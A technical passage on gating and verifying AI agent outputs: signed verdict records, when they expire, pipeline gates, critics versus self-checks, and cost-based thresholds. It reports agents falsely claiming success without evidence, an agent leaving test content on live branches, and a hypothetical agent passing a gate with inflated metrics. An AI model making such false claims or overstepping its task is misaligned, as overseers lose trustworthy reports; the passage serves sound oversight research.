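If the robot instead puts the cup inside and the sensor fails, the result is unknown. Repeating the action could do the same physical work twice, so the system lets the robot only observe again or stop. In simulated household tasks, ADF-EA made all three repairs that the tasks required and never improperly repeated an action when evidence was still missing.

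ADF-EA also separates a conclusion about a requirement from permission to act. Before the next action, it checks the action's arguments and prerequisites, the remaining budget, whether a suitable device is available, and whether policy allows the action. A certificate can establish a prerequisite but doesn't authorise an action on its own.

### An example record

The record below combines these formats for the data-analysis agent that merged two top-five rankings into a table of 25 rows. Suppose the agent has now produced a five-row table. A verifier recomputes both rankings from the sales data, judges whether the table answers the request and issues the record. The values are invented, and the fields marked "added" are a synthesis that doesn't come from the existing formats.

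| Field | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | Agent verdict, version 1 | VSA |
| Artifact | rankings.csv, hash 7c1e… | VSA |
| Intended use | October sales report | VSA |
| Requirement | "Show October's five best-selling and five most-returned products side by side, matched by rank", hash a04b… | VSA |
| Not checked | Whether sales figures exclude refunds | EIO-Agents |
| Verifier | Table-checker 2.3, with its model and prompt versions | VSA |
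| Acceptance threshold | 0.90 | Added |
| Role | Agent that inspects files and reruns queries | RAILS |
| Evidence | October sales file, hash e95d…; log of the recomputed rankings, hash 31fa… | VSA and RAILS |
| Upstream record | Verdict on the cleaning of the sales file, hash b82c… | VSA |
| Attempt | First | ADF-EA |
| Verdict | Accept | RAILS |
| Score | 0.96 | RAILS |
| Calibration population | 500 first-attempt tables from report-agent 4.1, one per task, labelled by people | Added |
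| Measured error rates | Accepted 360 of 400 correct tables and 3 of 100 wrong ones, in a separate sample from the same population | Added |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:05 UTC | VSA |
| Expiry | 10 November 2026, or earlier if the sales file changes or the upstream record is withdrawn | Added, based on ideas in RFC 9334 and ADF-EA |
| Withdrawal list | Where the verifier publishes the hashes of withdrawn records | Added |
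| Signature | Made with the verifier's key | VSA |

The record gives error counts because they show how uncertain the rates are. With three false accepts among 100 wrong tables, the true false-accept rate could be as high as 7.6%. The counts also let a relying party estimate precision for its own base rate. In the labelled sample, 80% of tables were correct before the check, and 99% of accepted tables were correct. If only 30% of tables were correct before the check, precision would be about 93% at a false-accept rate of 3% and about 84% at a rate of 7.6%. These estimates assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same.

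The score is more specific than the error rates. If it is well calibrated, about 96% of tables that score 0.96 are correct, slightly below the 99% for all accepted tables. A later step shouldn't count the score and the error rates as separate evidence for the table, since both describe the same check. The attempt number matters because the sample contains only first attempts, so neither figure would reliably apply to a third attempt.

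The record needs its own type, even though VSAs allow extra fields. Software that reads VSAs must ignore any field it doesn't recognise, so an ordinary VSA reader would ignore the expiry date and accept an expired record. If the record had its own type, the same software would reject it at the third of the seven checks.

The calibration and error-rate fields take the most work to fill in. In this example, people had to label 1,000 tables. A developer who hasn't done this work should enter "not measured", so that nobody mistakes a missing error rate for a low one.

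### When an old record stops applying

A recorded verdict no longer applies once the artifact changes. If someone rounds the figures in a table after the check, the table's hash no longer matches the one in the record, even though the change may be harmless. SLSA has a similar rule for code review, where any modification to a proposed change cancels its approvals, so that an attacker can't get a harmless change approved and then replace it with a malicious one. A pipeline can avoid unnecessary repeat checks by finishing the formatting before it calls the verifier.

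Combining approved pieces also produces a whole that nobody has reviewed. Some large software projects collect approved changes on a temporary branch before adding them to the main code. SLSA requires an attestation that the combined version contains exactly the approved changes, applied in order. This rules out secret additions, but two changes that work separately may still conflict. Similarly, an October report is wrong if it combines a correct October table with a correct September chart.

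The data an artifact was checked against can also change while the artifact stays the same. If a customer returns a product on 5 November and the company corrects the October sales file, the table's hash still matches. The table did agree with the file whose hash was e95d…, but it may no longer agree with the current file. The example record therefore expires when the sales file changes.

**The verifier was updated.** Suppose version 2.4 of the table-checker replaces version 2.3. The record of what version 2.3 concluded is still accurate, and so are the error rates measured for that version. If the new version is only faster, the developer has no reason to discard the verdict. If it fixes a bug in how the verifier ranked products with equal sales, the developer should withdraw the records for tables with ties. Anyone who stored "Lean accepted this proof" before the July 2026 kernel fix likewise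 has a reason to check the proof again.

Rerunning the old version may not reproduce its verdict, since some judges, such as the one in MCP-Atlas, can give different verdicts on identical input. EIO-Agents avoids this by rebuilding its decision from stored claims and evidence, without querying the models again. The rebuild shows that the decision follows from the models' earlier answers, but not that those answers were right.

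**The requirement was narrower than the later use.** Suppose a purchasing agent finds the record and uses the table to decide which products to reorder. The signature, hash and verdict are all valid, but the agent needs sales after refunds, which the verifier didn't check. Comparing the intended use in the record with the agent's use would reveal the mismatch, but it would be easier to miss if both had the same vague label, such as "sales planning".

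Software can compare SLSA's levels because they are ordered, so a file that meets Build Level 3 also meets Build Level 2. Requirements written in ordinary language seldom have such an order. To be safe, a pipeline would give each step a list of the exact requirements it accepts, identified by hash, and request a new check if it received a verdict on any other requirement.

A requirement can also be too narrow for its original purpose. SLSA describes a project that requires two people to review every change except those to documentation files, which the project identifies by the ending ".md". An attacker submits a malicious program called "help.md". The change satisfies every written rule, so an accurate record of compliance would not protect the project.

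**An upstream record was withdrawn.** The example verdict relies on an earlier verdict about the cleaning of the sales file. Suppose the verifier that issued it finds that the cleaning step dropped all sales from one region, and withdraws its record. The verdict on the table should then become unusable until someone checks the table again, even though the five rows might still be right. As in ADF-EA, the pipeline should keep the old record in its history so that people can see which reports relied on it.

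A system can find those reports only if each record lists the records it used. That list is optional in a VSA, so a pipeline that depends on withdrawals has to make it mandatory. Later steps also have to check for withdrawals. If a system downloads the withdrawal list once an hour and sends 40 reports an hour, up to 40 could go out between a withdrawal and the next download. RAILS reduces the harm by keeping decisions provisional until an appeal period ends, though this doesn't help once someone has read a report. Payment systems must be able to reverse any payment during that period.

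Reuse also spreads a single mistake. If ten later steps cite one record, they all depend on the same check, and a false accept affects all ten. A person who sees ten approvals could easily take them for ten independent confirmations.

### Why a signature proves origin and not correctness

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an agent from forging a verdict, as long as the agent can't use the verifier's key, but the verifier may still have signed a wrong verdict.

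An attack on TanStack, an open-source software project, shows that knowing where software came from doesn't establish that it is correct. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. They used poisoned cache files to get malicious code into the project's automated release pipeline, then obtained tokens that let them publish without directly compromising the project's publishing credentials.

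Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. Provenance is a signed record of how and where a build took place. It correctly identified TanStack's pipeline, but couldn't show that the pipeline was behaving as intended. A verifier whose policy required only Level 3 provenance from that pipeline could have issued an accurate VSA with the result "passed" for a package that steals passwords.

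The same limit applies to signatures from agents and reviewers. RAILS treats an agent's signature as proof that the agent made a statement, not that the statement is true. SLSA warns that a VSA offers no protection if someone has compromised the verifier. Its rules for code review also don't address reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

The IETF suggests that a relying party can ask a verifier for evidence about the verifier's own state before trusting its results. That evidence could reveal tampering with the table-checker, but an untampered table-checker still makes mistakes. In the sample behind the example record, it accepted 363 tables, 3 of them wrong, and would have signed all 363 verdicts.

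## Using verdicts to gate steps in an agent pipeline

A stored verdict has no effect until some part of the pipeline acts on it. At a gate, the next step runs only if a verdict allows it. For example, if the reporting agent writes its five-row table of rankings and the next step sends out the October report, a gate between them holds the report until the table passes.

The developer should have the gate check the file that the next step will use, not the agent's message about it. Deterministic checks that take little compute run first. A few lines of code can confirm that the table exists, has five rows and lists no product twice in the same ranking. A table that passes goes to a model judge, which handles questions that code can't settle, such as whether the table answers the request. A controller, which is an ordinary program, enforces the verdict by passing an accepted table to the next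 step and returning a rejected one to the agent with the reasons. It also counts attempts and, when the agent reaches the limit, stops the run or hands the table to a person.

### Gates at three levels of a task

VReAct, the design by Afoud and Wu, has a verifier for each of three levels of a task. They illustrate it with a software bug that makes timestamps lose their time zone:

| Level | What it specifies | What its verifier checks in the example |
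|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the user asked for | The test from the bug report passes, and the change fixes the bug and not just the test |
| Plan | The subtasks and how their results fit together | The rest of the test suite still passes |
| Step | One edit and its expected result | The edit applies, the file parses and its own tests pass |

A rejection sends the work back to the matching level. If every edit passes its own tests but together they break three other tests, the controller returns to the plan and redoes only the edits that the new plan affects. If an edit fails to apply three times, the controller ends the run, keeps the edits that already passed, and reports the level, the edit and the reason for the failure.

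VReAct also changes what the agent remembers. A ReAct agent rereads its whole transcript at every turn, including failed attempts. VReAct updates memory only after a verdict. If the verifier accepts a result, VReAct adds it to a ledger, with the condition it met and a pointer to the evidence. If the verifier rejects it, VReAct adds a short note on which check failed and why. For each subtask, the agent receives the objective, the checks it must pass and its earlier failures on that subtask, but no transcripts. This keeps rejected work out of later steps. However, a wrongly accepted result enters the ledger as established.

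Afoud and Wu have not yet built this memory or the plan-level verifier. Their pilot ran one 8-billion-parameter Llama model 47 times on questions that each need four lookups. Plain ReAct answered none of ten questions, with or without a planner. Its runs either hit a 12-step limit or, without that limit, repeated one tool call until the model's provider cut them off. With deterministic checks and no planner, the agent answered eight of the ten and abstained on the other two.

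The ten questions were five questions asked twice, and the second round reproduced the first exactly, so the result is four out of five. The checks may not explain this result, because the verified versions also had a rule that blocks repeated tool calls, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone could have prevented the endless repetition. No version gave a wrong answer, so the pilot doesn't measure how well the checks catch wrong answers.

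Deterministic checks led to eight of the nine corrections in the pilot, and a model judge led to one. The judge caught an agent submitting a placeholder instead of an answer, which three lines of code could also have caught. Afoud and Wu recommend using a judge during development, turning each mistake it repeatedly catches into a deterministic check, and keeping the judge for questions of meaning.

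Adding a planner to the verified agent cut its score from eight to one, though a total of one is hard to reconcile with two identical rounds, which should give an even number. In one failure, the agent had to identify the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England. It returned the wrong man in its second step. In its third, it asked who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the second step, and got James Cook. Both answers passed the step-level checks because they were non-empty, had the expected type and appeared in a retrieved text. A plan-level check could have caught the mismatch, since the third step needed a region and received a person.

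### Seventeen designs compared

There is much more data on coding agents. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of organising checks, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Each model had three attempts at each task. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of running the agent without the added check:

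| Type of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Agent sent back to check itself at the end | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for designs that reject the work | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for designs that reject the work |
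| Separate critic | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, the four critic designs gained 7.7 points on average and the eight self-checking designs gained 3.6. On 18 visual tasks, such as building games and charts, human raters preferred the critic's versions to the baseline by a net 13 to 24 points, compared with 3 points for the self-checking design tested there.

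Zhang and colleagues call the self-checking designs "completion gates", but these designs don't involve a verdict. The most expensive ones send the agent a message saying that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no check took place. Agents get the same message whether their work is correct or broken, and the system accepts whatever they submit next. Rechecking the work can also damage it. One agent, asked to recheck a deployment, pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed the task.

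The critic starts with a fresh context and receives the task and the agent's changes. In two of the four designs, it also sees the full record of the run, which raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% without consistently improving results. The critic runs its own tests but may not alter the work. In one task, an agent had written a search pattern for dates in log lines that contain an IP address. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, found that the pattern missed it and reported this to the agent, which fixed the pattern.

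The critic in the standard design can't block bad work. If it objects, the agent gets one chance to revise, and the system accepts the revision without another review. The gains therefore measure how much the critic's feedback helps, and the study doesn't report how often the critic approves wrong work. Allowing up to four rounds of review raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 66.1% and the cost per run from $0.47 to $0.77. Using four critics in a single round gave 65.8% accuracy at $0.62 per run.

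The effects vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Terminal-Bench, one critic design raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 19.0 points and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 1.2. On SWE-bench Verified, the same design added 17.2 points for Kimi and none for Qwen3.7-Max. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained more on Terminal-Bench from an unfounded rejection (17.9 points) than from any critic. Some of this variation is noise, since a single attempt can move a model's result by more than a point.

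Qwen3.7-Plus was the critic for all seven agents, so the study can't distinguish the benefit of a separate critic from the strengths of that model. It does suggest that the critic needn't be expensive, because Qwen3.7-Plus costs less than a quarter as much per output token as the two largest Qwen agents.

### When an agent passes its own work

Agents already check their own work, even without a gate. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these checks are for ten models on Terminal-Bench. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the environment as it was at that point and ran the official tests. They then compared the test result with the result of the agent's own first round of checks.

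The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions. The checks passed 90% of the correct solutions and about 39% of the wrong ones (the false-accept rate). Since only 32% of first solutions were correct, 52% of the solutions that passed should be correct by Bayes' rule. The measured figure was 51.5%.

| | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions correct | Detected errors repaired |
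|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% |

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than the much weaker Qwen model did, which fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. A pass from GPT-5.5 is still better evidence that a solution is correct, because more of its solutions are correct to begin with.

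Self-checking is still worthwhile. Average accuracy rose from 32% for first solutions to 57% at the end of the runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A controller could therefore act on an agent's report of failure, but would need other evidence before acting on its report of success.

All the agents used the same minimal software framework, and agents in other frameworks may behave differently. Luo and colleagues also relied on three language models to find the first complete solution and classify the checks. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, each model's labels for the solution and the checks were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time.

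### A gate for research claims

A gate can also decide whether a claim enters a report. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system for agents that run machine-learning experiments. Before a run, an approval gate checks that the agent has specified what evidence will count as success. Three agents must all approve, and the gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow, a tool that logs experiments. The gate accepts the claim only if the run exists, has the status "finished" and includes every required file. It checks the logged results only if the agent's specification includes them. Each stage allows up to two retries, after which the task goes to a person.

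In a test on eight tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent without gates claimed success on all eight but had the required evidence for none. With both the verification and approval gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the other, so Chen reports that the rate of false claims fell from 100% to 0%. This drop was guaranteed, because the test for a false claim repeats the verification gate's check.

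The case for the approval gate is weaker than it looks. Chen counts two false claims for a version without it, but also reports that this version's verification gate rejected both. The approval gate may have prevented two wasted runs, but it didn't stop any false claim that the verification gate would have let through. It also blocked a task that the version without it completed and verified.

EviBound's check rules out invented runs and missing files, but it can't verify that a run tested what the agent claims. An agent could measure accuracy on its training data, log 94% and save all the required files, and the claim would pass.

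*From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with stricter requirements for experiments on recommendation systems at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The code must carry out the proposed change, the run must finish, the comparison must follow the protocol, and the method must keep its defining mechanism. The system then checks separately whether the change caused the result. It withheld 5 of 14 candidate claims, for reasons such as insufficient evidence or a confounded comparison.

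Their results also show that passing a gate after retries can be weak evidence of quality. With up to three retries, the share of experiment proposals that passed rose from 73% to 100%. At the next gate, where the agent turns a proposal into code, the same kind of loop raised the code's completeness from 92% to 97%, but raised its agreement with the proposal only from 50% to 52%. The same model wrote and checked the work, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that it may have blind spots in both roles.

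### Reliability over ten steps

If an agent gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.95, it gets all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Suppose each step now has a gate that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent retries until the gate accepts. On each attempt, the output is correct and accepted with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

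0.01 / (0.9025 + 0.01) = 1.1%

and all ten steps are right with probability 0.989¹⁰, or about 90%. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the general formula. The gates are cheap in this example, because the agent needs only about 11 attempts for the ten steps.

With a retry limit, some runs stop before the end:

| Attempts allowed per step | All ten steps right | Finishes with an undetected error | Stops for help |
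|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 10% | 0% |

**Mistakes that repeat.** The table assumes that every attempt at a step is equally likely to be right, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the agent always gets 5% of steps wrong and the rest right, for example because it misreads the same instructions each time. Retries then can't fix anything. With unlimited retries, the gate eventually accepts a wrong output at each of those steps, and the chance that all ten steps are right is back to 60%. With three attempts, 60% of runs are right, 17% finish with an undetected error and 23% stop for help.

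This is a good reason to keep the retry limit low. In the same example, the chance that the agent can't do the step rises from 5% to 46% after one rejection and to 93% after two. If the gate then accepts the third attempt, the output is correct only 26% of the time. After two rejections, the controller should ask for help or change something, such as the plan or the model, before trying again.

The 20% false-accept rate may come from a test on other models' mistakes, and a verifier that shares the agent's blind spots would accept more of the agent's errors. The medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. If the gates accept 70% of this agent's errors, the chance that all ten steps are right falls from 90% to 68%, even with unlimited retries and independent attempts. The developer would see little sign of the problem, because the gates would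 accept only slightly more outputs than before.

Later gates often can't catch an error that an earlier gate missed. If the cleaning in step 2 drops one region's sales, a gate that compares the rankings with the incomplete file will accept them. The eight acceptances after step 2 then add no evidence that the report is right. A faulty plan has the same effect. If the plan is right 85% of the time and nothing checks it, the 90% becomes 76%.

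Early gates are therefore especially valuable. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 study of a four-agent pipeline, 60.7% of errors survived without checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. The gate after the first agent caught 75.4% of errors, almost as many as all the gates together (76.9%). The final check was at a disadvantage, however, because no agent came after it to correct the errors it found.

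Checking every step isn't always the cheapest policy. If a check can catch any error in a stretch of work, the agent can take k steps, check them together and redo all k if the check fails. Let ε be the error rate per step and c the cost of a check relative to a step. Zhao and colleagues show that the expected cost is lowest near

k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05 and c = 1, this gives 3.9, so the agent should check about every four steps. They tested this policy with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic problems, where its error rate was also about 5% per step. Checking every four steps raised the number of correct chains from 51 to 99 out of 100. But a program had condensed each four-step segment into one formula for the check, which is possible in few real tasks. Error rates also varied sharply within the chains, so the assumption of a constant rate was wrong even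 here.

Real gates can also be much weaker than the one in the example. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) evaluated a commercial agent from Leni, Dastidar's own company. On spreadsheet tasks, its verifier caught 8 of 40 wrong results and raised no false alarms on 357 correct ones. The agent repaired 6 of the 8. A gate that led to the same share of repairs after each of ten steps would raise the chance of getting all ten right from 60% to only 65%.

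A gate can even make things worse if the agent damages correct work in response to false alarms. Let p be the chance that a step is right, c the share of errors the gate catches, r the share of those that the agent repairs, f the share of correct outputs that the gate flags, and b the share of those that the agent then breaks. Dastidar shows that the gate helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95. If the gate catches 60% of errors and the agent repairs half of those, the agent fixes 1.5% of all steps. If the gate also flags 10% of correct outputs and the agent breaks a fifth of those, it ruins 1.9% of all steps, so the gate lowers overall accuracy.

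### Setting the threshold from costs

If the verifier gives a calibrated score, the developer can work out which outputs to accept, reject or send to a person. Let p be the probability that the output is correct. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong output, B the cost of rejecting a correct one and R the cost of a human review. For now, assume the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

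| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − p)A |
| Reject | pB |
| Send to a person | R |

Let p be the probability that a step is correct, A the loss from accepting an incorrect step, B the loss from rejecting a correct one, and R the loss from asking for a review. Without a reviewer, accepting has a lower expected loss than rejecting when p is above A/(A + B). With a reviewer, the gate should accept when p is above 1 − R/A, reject when p is below R/B, and ask for a review in between.

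Suppose a wrong table in the October report costs $100, rejecting a correct table costs $20 and a review costs $10. The gate should accept tables that score above 0.90, reject those below 0.50 and send the rest to a person. The earlier example record has this 0.90 threshold and a score of 0.96, so its table passes. If the report went to investors and a mistake cost $1,000, the threshold would be 0.99 and the gate would send the same table to a person.

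If R is more than AB/(A + B), which is $16.67 with the original costs, a review isn't worth its price at any score. Without reviews, the gate would accept tables that score above 0.83 and reject the rest.

Reviewers also miss some wrong outputs, which reduces the harm a review prevents. If a reviewer misses a share m of wrong outputs, the gate should accept when p is above 1 − R/((1 − m)A). With m = 0.3, the threshold in the $100 example falls from 0.90 to 0.86. The gate should therefore send fewer outputs to a less reliable reviewer.

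Many verifiers give only a verdict, without a probability. The developer can then use the verifier's precision, the share of passed outputs that are correct, in place of p. Solutions that passed the terminal agents' own checks were correct about 52% of the time. At that precision, skipping review makes sense only if a wrong result costs less than about twice as much as a review.

The score or precision must be measured on outputs like those that reach the gate, with separate figures for retries. The harm from an error also differs between gates in the same pipeline. A wrong table does little harm if a person will edit the draft anyway, but more if nine further steps build on it. An email or a payment may be impossible to take back, so the gate before it needs a higher threshold than the gate before a draft.
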